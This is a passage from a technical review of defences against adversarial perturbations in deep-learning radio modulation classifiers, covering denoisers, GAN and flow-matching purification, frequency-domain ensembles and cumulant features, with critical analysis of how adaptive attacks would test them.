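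This works best against random noise, which almost never resembles the difference between two valid signals. An attacker can choose a perturbation that does. Once it has moved a 16-QAM signal more than halfway to 64-QAM, the nearest valid signal is 64-QAM, and a perfect denoiser would complete the change. An adaptive attacker can also exploit D's own errors, since D is usually a neural network too. The gradient through both networks is

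$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(D(x)))=J_D(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u \mathcal{L}(f(u))\big|_{u=D(x)}$$

where $J_D$ is the matrix of D's derivatives. If D is differentiable, the attacker can run ordinary PGD with this gradient.

### Autoencoder pre-training

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a window of the signal into fewer numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the window from them. In autoencoder pre-training, the engineer trains both, then discards the decoder and uses the encoder's weights in the classifier, so the finished receiver contains no denoiser. A denoising autoencoder instead stays in the receiver and passes the reconstructed window to a separate classifier.

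In 2019, Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues tested pre-training on BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM windows from RML2018.01a. Their encoder had the same convolutional layers as the classifier, and these layers reduced 2,048 values to 256. They expected this compression to discard details that an attacker could exploit, though it might also lower accuracy on clean signals.

Without pre-training, the classifier was close to 100% accurate on signals above 14 dB SNR. FGSM with an ε of 0.1, or 17 dB SPR at unit power, lowered its accuracy by 30% or more on average. Pre-training greatly reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues plot the improvement but do not state its size in the text.

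One set of perturbations was computed against the pre-trained network itself. This attack was adaptive, since the defence has no other component. A second set came from an ordinary network with the same architecture. The pre-trained network resisted both sets, but the ordinary network was slightly more accurate on clean signals.

FGSM takes only one step, so the experiment doesn't rule out gradient masking. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues report similar results for other attacks but give no details. Pre-training also made attacks harder to detect from the network's output probabilities. The researchers planned to try a denoising autoencoder next.

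### Denoising autoencoders and generative networks

To train a denoising autoencoder, the engineer adds a disturbance η to each clean window and minimises the reconstruction error:

$$\min_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\eta)-x\|^2$$

The best possible denoiser D outputs the average of all clean windows that could have produced its input, weighted by their probability. This average may not be a valid signal. If a symbol is equally likely to have come from either of two constellation points, the output lies between them.

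The disturbance added to a denoiser's training signals can be random noise or a computed perturbation. A denoiser trained on computed perturbations may learn patterns specific to one attack on one classifier, so it may not work against unfamiliar attacks, which is also a concern with adversarial training.

In a GAN, a discriminator also pushes the output to resemble a real signal. Shtaiwi, El Ouadrhiri and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture GAN For Modulation Classification Resiliency Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a separate generator for each of BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM. A single generator sometimes produced only the three PSK modulations, a common GAN failure called mode collapse.

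For a received window r, the defence searches for the generator $G_i$ and input h that reproduce it best:

$$\min_{i,\,h}\ \|G_i(h)-r\|_2^2$$

The search starts from several random values of h and follows the gradient. The classifier then receives the generated signal instead of r. Each generator produces only one modulation, so choosing a generator already identifies the modulation. An adaptive attacker would therefore try to make the wrong generator fit best.

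The classifier was about 99% accurate without an attack. Under attack, accuracy with the defence averaged about 81%, and accuracy on 8PSK rose from 9% to about 70%. Shtaiwi and colleagues generated the attack with untargeted FGSM on a substitute network, so it used no knowledge of the real classifier and didn't account for the generators. They don't state the perturbation's strength or the defended classifier's accuracy on clean signals.

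The source of their data is also unclear. They say they trained the classifier on RML2016.10a, but they list windows of 1,024 samples at 30 dB SNR, and that dataset has neither. They probably simulated the signals themselves.

The receiver has to repeat the search for every window. With ten starting points and 200 steps each, four generators would need 8,000 forward and backward passes per window. Shtaiwi and colleagues argue that four generators add no complexity because they are trained in advance, but training in advance doesn't reduce this search.

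### A GAN combined with a detector

In 2025, Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *Robust Generative Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Intelligent Modulation Recognition*, avoided this search by giving the received window directly to a generator G. They trained G on pairs of clean and perturbed windows to reproduce the clean one. They then measured what G had removed, x − G(x), and added random noise Δn of the same power:

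$$x_r=G(x)+\Delta n$$

This is meant to destroy the pattern of the perturbation while adjusting the noise to its strength.

The system has two classifiers. One learned from clean windows and the other from regenerated adversarial windows. A detector estimates the probability μ that the window is attacked, and the system combines their outputs:

$$f(x)=(1-\mu)\,f_{\text{clean}}(x)+\mu\,f_{\text{adv}}(x_r)$$

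The experiment used RML2016.10b, a dataset with ten modulations, at 10 dB SNR. The strongest attack lowered the undefended ResNet's accuracy by 64.91% at an ε of 0.0015. This ε corresponds to an SPR of about 16.5 dB under the relation between ε and PNR that Zhang, Ma and colleagues give. The same relation implies a window norm of about 0.16, which supports the earlier evidence that windows in this family of datasets don't have unit energy.

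At this strength, the system was 10.78% more accurate than adversarial training and 15.02% more accurate than training with Gaussian noise. Its clean accuracy was 99.63%, compared with 81.61% and 88.71% for the other two.

The clean accuracies cover only windows that the undefended classifier got right, so 99.63% at 10 dB SNR is the share of those windows that the system still classified correctly, not its accuracy on all windows. The selection also favours a system that keeps the original classifier, because it leaves out any windows that the original gets wrong and an adversarially trained classifier gets right.

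The attacks used perturbations computed on three other networks and were not adaptive, since they did not target the generator or the detector. If an attacker can push μ close to zero, the output comes almost entirely from the original, undefended classifier. A proper test would attack the combined output and average the gradient over draws of the added noise.

### The flow-matching denoiser

Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a denoiser without using any attacks. Their method, flow matching, learns how to turn random noise gradually into a signal. During training, they mix a clean window x with Gaussian noise ε:

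$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

In this subsection, plain ε in an equation is this noise, not the attack's limit. At t = 0, the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1, it is the clean window. As t increases, the mixture moves with velocity

$$v=\frac{dx_t}{dt}=x-\varepsilon=\frac{x-x_t}{1-t}$$

The network receives $x_t$ and t and predicts the clean window, $x_\theta$. Substituting this prediction for x gives a predicted velocity, and the training loss is the squared error between the two velocities:

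$$v_\theta=\frac{x_\theta-x_t}{1-t},\qquad L=\mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta-v\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\|x_\theta-x\|^2}{(1-t)^2}$$

Subtraction gives the last form, which is the loss of a denoising autoencoder with more weight on lightly corrupted windows. The best prediction is therefore again an average of plausible clean windows. This average can lie outside the set of clean signals, although Liu and colleagues describe the result as a projection onto that set.

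To generate a new signal, one would start at t = 0 and take many small steps. An attacked window is already close to a clean one, so Liu and colleagues start at a later time $t_{\text{start}}$ and go to t = 1 in one step:

$$x_{t_{\text{start}}}+(1-t_{\text{start}})\,v_\theta=x_\theta$$

The defense passes the received window to the denoising network with a fixed start time, without adding noise first, and classifies the output. One pass is enough because the denoising step returns the network's prediction.

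The start time tells the network how much noise to expect. A low value removes more of the input and a high value leaves more of it intact. Assuming unit-power windows and noise of unit variance, the expected ratio of signal to noise is

$$10\log_{10}\frac{t^2}{2(1-t)^2}$$

which gives the first row of the table below. The other rows are results from Liu and colleagues for a ResNet on the 24 modulations of RML2018.01a at 10 dB SNR. MIM is BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next.

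| | Start 0.70 | Start 0.80 | Start 0.85 | Start 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected signal-to-noise ratio (calculated) | 4.3 dB | 9.0 dB | 12.1 dB | 16.1 dB |
| Clean accuracy | 37.69% | 53.50% | 70.00% | 80.39% |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 38.97% | 44.97% | 42.30% | 37.89% |
| PGD, limit 0.2 | 36.70% | 38.63% | 37.10% | 34.07% |
| MIM, limit 0.1 | 39.40% | 39.23% | 34.60% | 29.50% |
| MIM, limit 0.2 | 28.83% | 25.77% | 22.83% | 19.17% |
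| AutoAttack, limit 0.1 | 32.33% | 41.00% | 46.73% | 49.30% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 34.22% | 50.46% | 60.12% | 71.50% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 iterations | 36.33% | 46.67% | 61.25% | 70.67% |

If the windows have unit power, the L-infinity limits of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to SPRs of 17 and 11 dB. However, Liu and colleagues define adversarial inputs as numbers between 0 and 1. If they rescaled the windows to that range, a constant-amplitude signal would lose 6 dB, and both SPRs would fall by the same amount.

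Clean accuracy more than doubles as the start time rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Accuracy under PGD peaks between those values, and stronger perturbations need an earlier start. Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 as a compromise. They say the choice required no information about the attack, but they considered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in making it.

Some of the accuracy lost on clean signals at early start times may come from a scale mismatch. In training, the signal's amplitude is multiplied by t, but the received window enters the network at full amplitude. At a start time of 0.70, its amplitude is 43% larger than in training. Multiplying the window by the start time would correct this, and the effect on accuracy would be easy to measure.

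The "clean" training windows also contain channel noise at 10 dB SNR, which the network learns to reproduce along with the signal. Suppose this noise is white, has variance s² on each input number and fills some frequencies where there is no signal. The best denoiser multiplies the input at those frequencies by

$$\frac{t\,s^2}{t^2s^2+(1-t)^2}$$

With unit total power and a start time of 0.85, this factor is about 0.70, so the denoiser removes only about half of a perturbation's power there. A start time of 0.70 removes about 92% but also leaves less of the real signal. Training on windows with a higher SNR might improve this trade-off.

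### The comparison with adversarial training

Liu and colleagues compared the denoiser at a start time of 0.85 with the same ResNet adversarially trained using ten-step PGD at a limit of 0.16. The denoiser's clean accuracy was 70.00%, compared with about 63.5% for the adversarially trained ResNet, a relative improvement of 10.20%. Under PGD attack, the denoiser's accuracy was at least 20.58% higher in relative terms at every strength tested.

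Its advantage was largest under DeepFool, with 60.12% versus 30.16% after five steps, and under Carlini–Wagner, with 61.25% versus 32.12% after nine iterations. It was smallest under MIM, where the minimum relative gain was 4.09%, or between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points, depending on the attack strength at which it occurred.

Training the denoiser took 1.21 GPU-hours, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training, because it used only clean windows and random noise. Using the denoiser also doesn't require retraining the classifier.

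The receiver has to run the denoiser on every window, which adds computation that adversarial training doesn't. The denoiser is a six-layer transformer with 256 features per position, which implies about 4.7 million weights if its inner layers have the usual width. The ResNet, as described, has roughly 80,000. Liu and colleagues report training times but not how long the denoiser takes to run.

### Did the attacks include the denoiser?

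Liu and colleagues describe no attack computed through the denoiser, and their results suggest that the attacks targeted the classifier alone.

AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as plain PGD. Yet at a start time of 0.85 and a limit of 0.1, accuracy was 46.73% under AutoAttack and 42.30% under plain PGD. At a start time of 0.90, the gap was more than 11 points. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the figures are multiples of 1/3,000, which suggests 3,000 test windows, and a gap of 4.43 points would then be about 3.5 standard errors.

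Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack for only ten iterations, which could explain some of the gap. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), which tests denoisers for images, used 100 iterations of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 200 of PGD. AutoAttack's versions of PGD shorten their steps as they progress, and its random search can do little in ten attempts.

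AutoAttack may also have found smaller perturbations. One of its four attacks, FAB, searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and even slight denoising can undo such a change. AutoAttack's results fit this explanation, since accuracy mostly rises with the start time, as it does under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. But this explains the gap only if AutoAttack targeted the classifier without the denoiser, because an attack on the full system would search for perturbations that remain effective after denoising.

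MIM's strength also suggests that the attacks didn't account for the denoiser. Its momentum helps perturbations transfer from one network to another, and Liu and colleagues attribute its success here to transferability, which matters much less if the attacker already has the gradient of the whole system. At a start time of 0.70, accuracy was slightly higher under PGD, BIM and MIM than with no attack. This could be because the clean test used different windows or because the perturbations didn't account for the denoiser.

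The large advantage under DeepFool may result from an unequal test. Liu and colleagues set DeepFool to overshoot the decision boundary by only 0.01% of the perturbation's length. A perturbation fitted this closely to one network should seldom fool another, yet the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 30.16%, so they probably recomputed the perturbation for that network. If they didn't also recompute it for the denoised system, they compared a white-box attack on one defence with a transferred attack on the other.

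The denoiser is differentiable and adds no random noise at test time, so the decisive experiment is simple. The evaluator would run PGD through the denoiser and the classifier at a start time of 0.85 and a limit of 0.1, with 10, 40 and 200 steps and several random starts. A second run would use the difference of logits ratio loss, and a third would replace the denoiser's derivative with the identity. A window should count as robust only if it is still classified correctly under all of these attacks and the transferred ones.

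MIM already limits the result to at most 34.60% on the same windows. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD was at most about 35%, so it would need the same tests. If the denoiser still matched or outperformed it, the denoiser's higher clean accuracy and less demanding training would make it the better choice for a receiver that can handle the extra computation. If the denoiser's accuracy fell close to that of the undefended classifier, the defence would work only against attackers who don't know about it.

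### Filtering and reconstruction

Several other defences clean the signal without flow matching. Homomorphic filtering takes the logarithm of a signal, filters the result and then takes the exponential. The logarithm turns products into sums, so the filter can separate slowly varying factors from quickly varying ones. In *HFAD*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use it to weaken high frequencies, which they consider a main source of vulnerability, and combine it with data augmentation. An earlier paper on the method, *Homomorphic Filtering Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, describes weakening low frequencies instead.

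Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that clean accuracy stays high and that the filter withstands a wide range of white-box attacks. Their abstract doesn't state how much clean accuracy falls or whether the attacks were designed to account for the filter. An adaptive attacker could put the perturbation's power at frequencies that the filter has to pass. The same is true of the low-pass filter that Zhang and colleagues combined with smoothing. Ke and colleagues have already designed an attack that confines the perturbation to a narrow band so that a filter can't remove it, according to Zhang, Ma and colleagues.

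Collaborative VQMAE (2025) uses a vector-quantised masked autoencoder. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of a signal. Vector quantisation replaces each group of internal features with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so a small disturbance often disappears. Like rounding, this step masks gradients, so a fair test has to substitute a smooth gradient at this step.

Hong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconstruction-Based Defense Framework for Automatic Modulation Recognition*, also reconstruct the signal before classifying it. Liu and colleagues describe this framework and Collaborative VQMAE in their review of earlier work, but do not report clean accuracy or attack results for either. Liu and colleagues expect reconstruction and quantisation errors to make methods of the second kind less effective under strong attacks.

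*Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoencoder that keeps only its largest internal features, selected with a threshold based on the features' statistics, and decodes them into a cleaned signal. Training begins with reconstruction alone, then adds a penalty that favours fewer active features, and finally adds a penalty for differences in meaning between the cleaned and original signals. An engineer can put the autoencoder in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier.

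The tests used 12 simulated digital modulations with fading channels. Accuracy under attack, with the autoencoder in place, was as follows:

| Classifier | White-box, targeted | White-box, untargeted | Black-box, targeted | Black-box, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Transformer | 83.2% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 89.4% |

Zheng and colleagues found lower accuracy under targeted attacks than under untargeted ones in all four comparisons. This is unusual because an untargeted attacker accepts any error, so it can always reuse a targeted perturbation and do at least as well. The results suggest that the untargeted attacks were not close to the worst case.

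The autoencoder's contribution also seems small. Removing it lowered accuracy under strong attacks by only 4.02% for the convolutional network and 2.36% for the transformer. If these attacks were comparable to those in the table, the classifiers kept around 80% accuracy without the autoencoder. Maroto and colleagues' undefended networks, by comparison, fell below 20% on RML2018.01a at 20 dB SPR.

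Zheng and colleagues say that the method balances robustness with high accuracy on clean signals, but in the abstract they don't give a figure for clean accuracy or say whether the white-box attack included the autoencoder. Keeping only the largest features can interfere with gradients, as it did in one of the image networks that Croce and Hein tested, so a random search such as Square Attack would be a useful check.

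### Adaptive attacks on image denoisers

Adaptive attacks have broken image-denoising defences that had seemed strong. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image back towards the training data, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Their attack on Defense-GAN, which Shtaiwi and colleagues adapted for radio, was less successful, leaving it 55% accurate on handwritten digits.

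Some of these defences resisted attack better than others, as did some of the image-compression defences in *Keep It Real*. A radio denoiser might therefore withstand an adaptive attack, but good results against perturbations computed for the classifier alone are weak evidence that it will.

Newer image defences use diffusion models, which learn to reverse the gradual addition of noise, much as flow matching does. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual test methods, including a substitute gradient based on the assumption that the denoised image is close to the clean one. Most diffusion denoisers first add random noise to the image, so tests also average gradients over random draws of that noise.

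*NADD* (2026) explains that the added noise is meant to drown out the perturbation before the model removes both. With too much noise, the model reconstructs a plausible image of the wrong class. Liu and colleagues don't add noise, but their method has a similar trade-off, because an early start time can turn one modulation into another even without an attack.

Some audio defences also skip the added noise. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes a denoiser called DAP that works directly on the attacked recording. DAP preserves the sound better, but it needs a large set of adversarial recordings for training and takes longer to run. The paper also describes a method that estimates a separate noise level for each input. A radio receiver could choose its start time in the same way, but an attacker could then try to influence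 the choice.

Adding noise would also make certification by randomized smoothing possible for radio, with the denoiser and modulation classifier together as the base classifier. The receiver would only have to scale each noisy copy to match the start time before denoising it.

However, the certificate would be weak. At a start time of 0.85, the matching noise gives a smoothing SNR of 12.1 dB, so even 10,000 unanimous votes for a 1,024-sample window would certify only an SPR of 35.1 dB. Starting at 0.70 would improve this to 27.3 dB, but clean accuracy there was only 37.69% even without the added noise.

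## Frequency features, cumulants and mixed receivers

An engineer can change the classifier's input instead of retraining the network or cleaning the signal. The receiver might classify the signal's spectrum, compute a few statistics whose theoretical values are known for each modulation, or combine several classifiers with different inputs. An attacker who doesn't know the design may then compute a perturbation against an ordinary IQ network, which differs from the system the receiver uses.

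### Classifying the spectrum

Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020), in *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, apply a discrete Fourier transform to each window before classification:

$$X[p]=\sum_{k=0}^{W-1}x[k]\,e^{-j2\pi pk/W}$$

The network receives the real and imaginary parts of X instead of I and Q. The tests used four modulations (CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK) from RML2016.10b at 18 dB SNR. The attacker had the architecture and parameters of a network trained on IQ samples, but knew nothing about the frequency network. Accuracy for the convolutional version was as follows:

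| Input | Clean | FGSM | BIM, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ samples | 98.92% | 23.58% | 20.56% |
| Spectrum | 99.19% | 76.81% | 73.47% |

Most of the frequency network's remaining errors were confusions between PAM4 and QPSK.

The attack's strength is uncertain. Sahay and colleagues describe it as 2% additive power, which is an SPR of 17 dB, but their formula multiplies a gradient of length 1 by 0.02. That would give an SPR of 34 dB if the windows have an L2 norm of 1, or 12.6 dB if the norm is 0.085, the value that filtering measurements on the related dataset suggest.

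The frequency network resists the attack only because it has learned a different function of the same signal. The transform multiplies the energy of every window by the same constant, so it leaves the SPR unchanged. It also loses no information, because an inverse transform recovers the window exactly.

There is less reason to expect a fully connected network to learn a different function when its input is the spectrum. Its first layer computes weighted sums of all its inputs, and a Fourier transform is also a set of weighted sums, so the network can represent the same functions with either input. Averaged over the range of FGSM powers, switching to the spectrum gained the fully connected network 10.8 percentage points and the convolutional network 38.3. But a network with both convolutional and recurrent layers gained only 13.3 points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

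### The Assorted Deep Ensemble

In *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021) combined both kinds of input in one receiver, after measuring how well attacks transfer between architectures and between inputs. One of their two datasets had the same four modulations as before. The other had OOK, 8ASK, BPSK and FM windows from RML2018.01a, downsampled from 1,024 samples to 128. They name RML2016.10a as the source of the first dataset, but they used 6,000 windows per modulation at one SNR, and RML2016.10a has only 1,000. They probably used RML2016.10b again.

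The table shows accuracy on the second dataset at 18 dB SNR under an FGSM attack computed against the IQ network in each row.

| Architecture | IQ, 18 dB SPR | Spectrum, 18 dB SPR | IQ, 8 dB SPR | Spectrum, 8 dB SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 88.0% | 91.7% | 51.7% | 70.7% |
| Convolutional | 95.2% | 96.5% | 43.8% | 87.2% |
| Recurrent | 69.5% | 95.5% | 54.2% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 58.7% | 72.5% | 25.9% | 40.4% |

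Some of these attacks may have been weak even against their own target. The recurrent IQ network's accuracy stayed between 69% and 70% as the perturbation's power rose tenfold, from 28 to 18 dB SPR. Masked gradients or a faulty attack may explain this. A weak perturbation would also transfer poorly to other networks.

The Assorted Deep Ensemble averages the output probabilities of convolutional and convolutional-recurrent networks, half of them trained on IQ samples and half on spectra. With the published setting of M = 4, the algorithm trains eight networks, presumably two copies of each combination with different starting weights. Each network learns from 30 noisy copies of every training window, so training with noise may account for part of the robustness. With F for the Fourier transform, the ensemble's output is

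$$\bar p(x)=\frac{1}{2M}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{M}g_i(Fx)\right)$$

Sahay and colleagues computed perturbations on VT-CNN2, a network outside the ensemble, and transferred them. Under BIM at 10 dB SPR on the first dataset, accuracy was

| Receiver | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undefended VT-CNN2 | 22.23% |
| Ensemble with one architecture and one kind of input | 25.94% |
| One network trained with Gaussian noise | 47.86% |
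| Autoencoder pre-training | 65.33% |
| Assorted Deep Ensemble | 90.53% |

The ordinary ensemble barely helped, so the mixture of architectures and inputs matters more than the number of networks. On the second dataset, the mixed ensemble did about as well as autoencoder pre-training.

The ensemble also kept at least 93% accuracy under transferred Carlini–Wagner attacks at six confidence levels. A higher confidence level should push the perturbed signal further past the decision boundary, which helps the attack transfer. But when the attack was on IQ samples, VT-CNN2's accuracy rose from 16.5% at the lowest level to 94.1% at the highest, so the higher-confidence attacks mostly failed against the model they targeted. The attacks on spectra are better evidence of poor transfer, because they kept VT-CNN2's accuracy below 19% at every level while the ensemble's stayed above 98%.

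The choice of modulations makes the task easier. Sahay and colleagues picked the four in the first dataset because networks classified them equally well with either input, which partly explains why clean accuracy did not fall. Neither dataset includes 16-QAM or 64-QAM, the pair that a 19.2 dB perturbation can make identical.

With the PNR fixed at 5 dB, the ensemble's accuracy was stable for SNRs above 2 dB, and all the receivers did poorly below that. At 2 dB SNR, this PNR gives an SPR of −3 dB, so the perturbation has enough power to replace the signal with one of another modulation. The ensemble still worked, which shows that a transferred FGSM perturbation is far from the worst case.

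### Attacking every network at once

Sahay's Purdue University thesis, *Mitigating Adversarial Interference in Deep Learning-based Wireless Signal Classification Receivers*, presents both designs as defences against black-box attackers, who have only partial knowledge of the receiver or none. For white-box attackers, it instead proposes a network trained on perturbed signals, together with a detector.

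The distinction matters because nothing in the ensemble blocks a white-box attack. The Fourier transform is linear, so an attacker can compute gradients through it as easily as through the low-pass filter in filtered randomized smoothing. Each gradient takes one extra inverse Fourier transform. The attacker then runs PGD on the loss of the averaged output $\bar p$, with eight backward passes per step instead of one.

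*Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2022) shows that attackers can optimise through the transform in practice. Its attack starts with random values at chosen frequencies, converts them into a time-domain perturbation with an inverse Fourier transform, clips the result to an L-infinity limit, and repeatedly updates the spectrum to mislead the classifier.

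An ensemble can still force a white-box attacker to use more power. If the eight networks have gradients of equal length in unrelated directions, the average gradient is √8 times shorter than each one, so the attacker needs eight times the power, or 9 dB more, to change the average output by the same amount. If copies of the same design have similar gradients, only four directions are unrelated, and the advantage is 6 dB. These are linear estimates, and networks that learn the same task usually share some weaknesses, which would reduce the benefit.

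The published tests of the ensemble don't measure this, because they use only attacks generated from VT-CNN2. Sahay and colleagues expect similar results if the attacker uses one of the ensemble's own networks, but they test neither that nor an attack on all the networks together. In *Golden Ratio Search*, Sadhukhan, Shankar and Kalyani (2024) tested a white-box attack, which searches for the lowest effective power, against several defences, including ensembles. In the abstract, they describe the attack as powerful and say it needs minimal power, but they give no separate figures for ensembles.

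### Likelihood tests and cumulants

Older receivers classified signals with likelihood tests or hand-chosen features. At high SNR, a likelihood test in effect picks the constellation whose points lie closest to the symbols. An attacker who wants BPSK classified as QPSK therefore has to move the symbols about halfway to the QPSK points. This requires a signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) of 8.3 dB, which is far more perturbation power than successful attacks on neural networks need.

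This robustness requires the receiver to know the channel's parameters. According to Maroto and colleagues, even a small error in them greatly reduces the test's accuracy, so a receiver can't simply estimate them. Including the uncertainty in the formula makes the calculation much slower, and the test still doesn't outperform neural networks.

Hand-chosen features need less information. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (2016), an early paper on classifying raw IQ samples, used 32 of them as its baseline. They were the first two moments of the first two powers of four quantities (the signal, its amplitude, its phase and the absolute value of its phase), each at time lags of 0 and 8 samples. A support vector machine and a small dense network performed best with these features.

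Cumulants are combinations of such moments. The fourth-order cumulant $C_{42}$, divided by the square of the signal's power, is

$$C_{42}=\frac{E|x|^4-|E[x^2]|^2-2\,(E|x|^2)^2}{(E|x|^2)^2}$$

where E is the average over the window. A phase rotation or a change of amplitude leaves it unchanged. The numerator is zero on average for the Gaussian noise in a receiver, and the numerators of independent signals add, so noise doesn't bias it. Recent designs still use cumulants. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) combines them with amplitude, phase, frequency and cyclic features, and *Large Language Models Can Perform Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) gives similar statistics to a language model.

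Cumulants also lose information. *LinksIQ* (2020) points out that they ignore the order of the samples, and that this order can help tell modulations apart in realistic conditions.

### How far an attacker can move C42

For symbols x with unit average power and a small perturbation δ, a first-order calculation gives the change in $C_{42}$ for all the modulations in the table below:

$$\Delta C_{42}\approx 4\,E\!\left[\left(|x|^2-E|x|^4\right)\mathrm{Re}(x^*\delta)\right]$$

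The attacker raises the value by pushing strong symbols outwards and weak ones inwards, and lowers it by doing the reverse. Under a limit on average power, the largest possible change is

$$|\Delta C_{42}|_{\max}\approx 4\cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SPR}/20}\sqrt{E|x|^6-(E|x|^4)^2}$$

These values are calculated from the constellations, with one sample per symbol and no noise:

| Modulation | $C_{42}$ | Largest first-order change at 20 dB SPR |
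|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −2 | 0 |
| PAM4 | −1.36 | 0.19 |
| QPSK and 8PSK | −1 | 0 |
| 16-QAM | −0.68 | 0.19 |
| 64-QAM | −0.619 | 0.23 |
| 256-QAM | −0.605 | 0.24 |

The first-order formula predicts a change for 16-QAM that is three times its gap of 0.061 to 64-QAM and slightly more than the 0.16 needed to reach the midpoint between 16-QAM and QPSK. However, the formula overstates the change towards QPSK. Optimising the three amplitudes of 16-QAM directly lowers the value by at most 0.15, to −0.83, just short of the midpoint at −0.84. At 20 dB SPR, the feature therefore has almost no margin left for distinguishing attacked 16-QAM from QPSK.

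QPSK is different because all its symbols have the same amplitude, so the first-order change is zero. An attacker who can shift each symbol by at most a tenth of its amplitude can move $C_{42}$ by only about 0.04 in either direction.

This protection fails if the amplitudes already vary. At 10 dB SNR, a direct-access attacker can see the noise in the window and exaggerate the amplitude variations it causes. The first-order change for QPSK is then about 0.17, which is enough to cross the midpoint to 16-QAM. An attacker who transmits the perturbation before the noise enters can't do this.

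Concentrating the perturbation's power also helps the attacker, because the fourth-power term in the formula weights large values heavily. In a noiseless window of 128 QPSK symbols, putting the entire 20 dB perturbation into one symbol changes $C_{42}$ by 0.09. With 1,024 symbols, the same SPR allows a larger spike, and the change is 0.26. Clipping unusually strong samples before computing the cumulant would limit this attack.

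$C_{42}$ can therefore separate BPSK from QPSK and QAM under attack, since those gaps are at least 1. It can keep QPSK from being classified as QAM if the SNR is high and the attack can't change any single sample much. It can't separate any pair among 16-QAM, 64-QAM and 256-QAM under attack, and it doesn't distinguish QPSK from 8PSK even without one.

### Classical classifiers under attack

In one of their 2021 papers, Maroto and colleagues attacked a classifier that applied logistic regression to higher-order cumulants. They compared it with two networks on BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM at 20 dB SNR, using the same 20-step white-box PGD attack on each.

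| Classifier | Clean | 25 dB SPR | 20 dB SPR | 15 dB SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulants | 97.7% | 27.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| VT_CNN2_BF | 100% | 50.0% | 48.5% | 25.9% |
| ResNet | 100% | 39.3% | 27.9% | 15.2% |

The cumulants were less robust than either network at every strength. Maroto and colleagues explain that ordinary noise is uncorrelated, while a perturbation depends on both the signal and the classifier, so it can shift the cumulants a lot. Adding channel noise after the attack didn't help. Accuracy was still 25.0% at 20 dB and zero at 15 dB.

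The result is worse than the calculation for $C_{42}$ predicts. With thresholds at the midpoints, BPSK and QPSK should still be classified correctly under a 20 dB attack, giving 50% accuracy, but the classifier's accuracy was only half that. Pulse shaping may be responsible, since it makes the amplitude of a QPSK signal vary between symbols. Logistic regression also doesn't have to place its boundaries at the midpoints, and some cumulants are sensitive to phase.

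Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019) also attacked conventional classifiers in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, but with transferred perturbations. Using the eight digital modulations of RML2016.10a, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on a dense network with four hidden layers, then tested the perturbed signals on nearest-neighbour, support vector machine, naive Bayes, linear discriminant, decision tree, random forest and two boosting classifiers. Accuracy dropped clearly for all of them, and Usama and colleagues conclude that the conventional methods are equally vulnerable.

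Usama and colleagues describe each input as a vector of 256 raw numbers, 128 for I and 128 for Q, so this experiment doesn't test cumulants or other expert features. It shows that changing the learning algorithm gives little protection when the input stays the same. They plot the accuracies without stating the perturbation's power, so readers can't compare the drop in accuracy with those caused by other attacks.

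### Noise, short windows and echoes

Using cumulants also lowers accuracy on clean signals. Noise doesn't bias the numerator of $C_{42}$, but it adds to the power in the denominator, which pulls the values for all modulations towards zero. Noise also makes estimates from a limited number of symbols less precise. The table shows roughly how many symbols a receiver needs to tell two modulations apart with 95% accuracy using $C_{42}$ alone. These numbers are calculated from the variance of the estimate, and SNR is per symbol after filtering.

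| SNR per symbol | QPSK or 16-QAM | 16-QAM or 64-QAM |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | under 10 | 770 |
| 10 dB | 30 | 2,000 |
| 0 dB | 3,200 | 100,000 |

At 8 samples per symbol, a 1,024-sample window contains 128 symbols. With so few symbols, $C_{42}$ would separate 16-QAM from 64-QAM only about 75% of the time, even without noise. The classifier of Maroto and colleagues did much better on clean signals, so it must have used information beyond $C_{42}$. They consider the 128-sample windows of RML2016.10a too short for cumulants.

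Echoes can be more harmful than noise. If a channel adds copies of the signal delayed by whole symbols, with path gains $h_k$, then

$$C_{42}^{\text{received}}=C_{42}\,\frac{\sum_k|h_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k|h_k|^2\right)^2}$$

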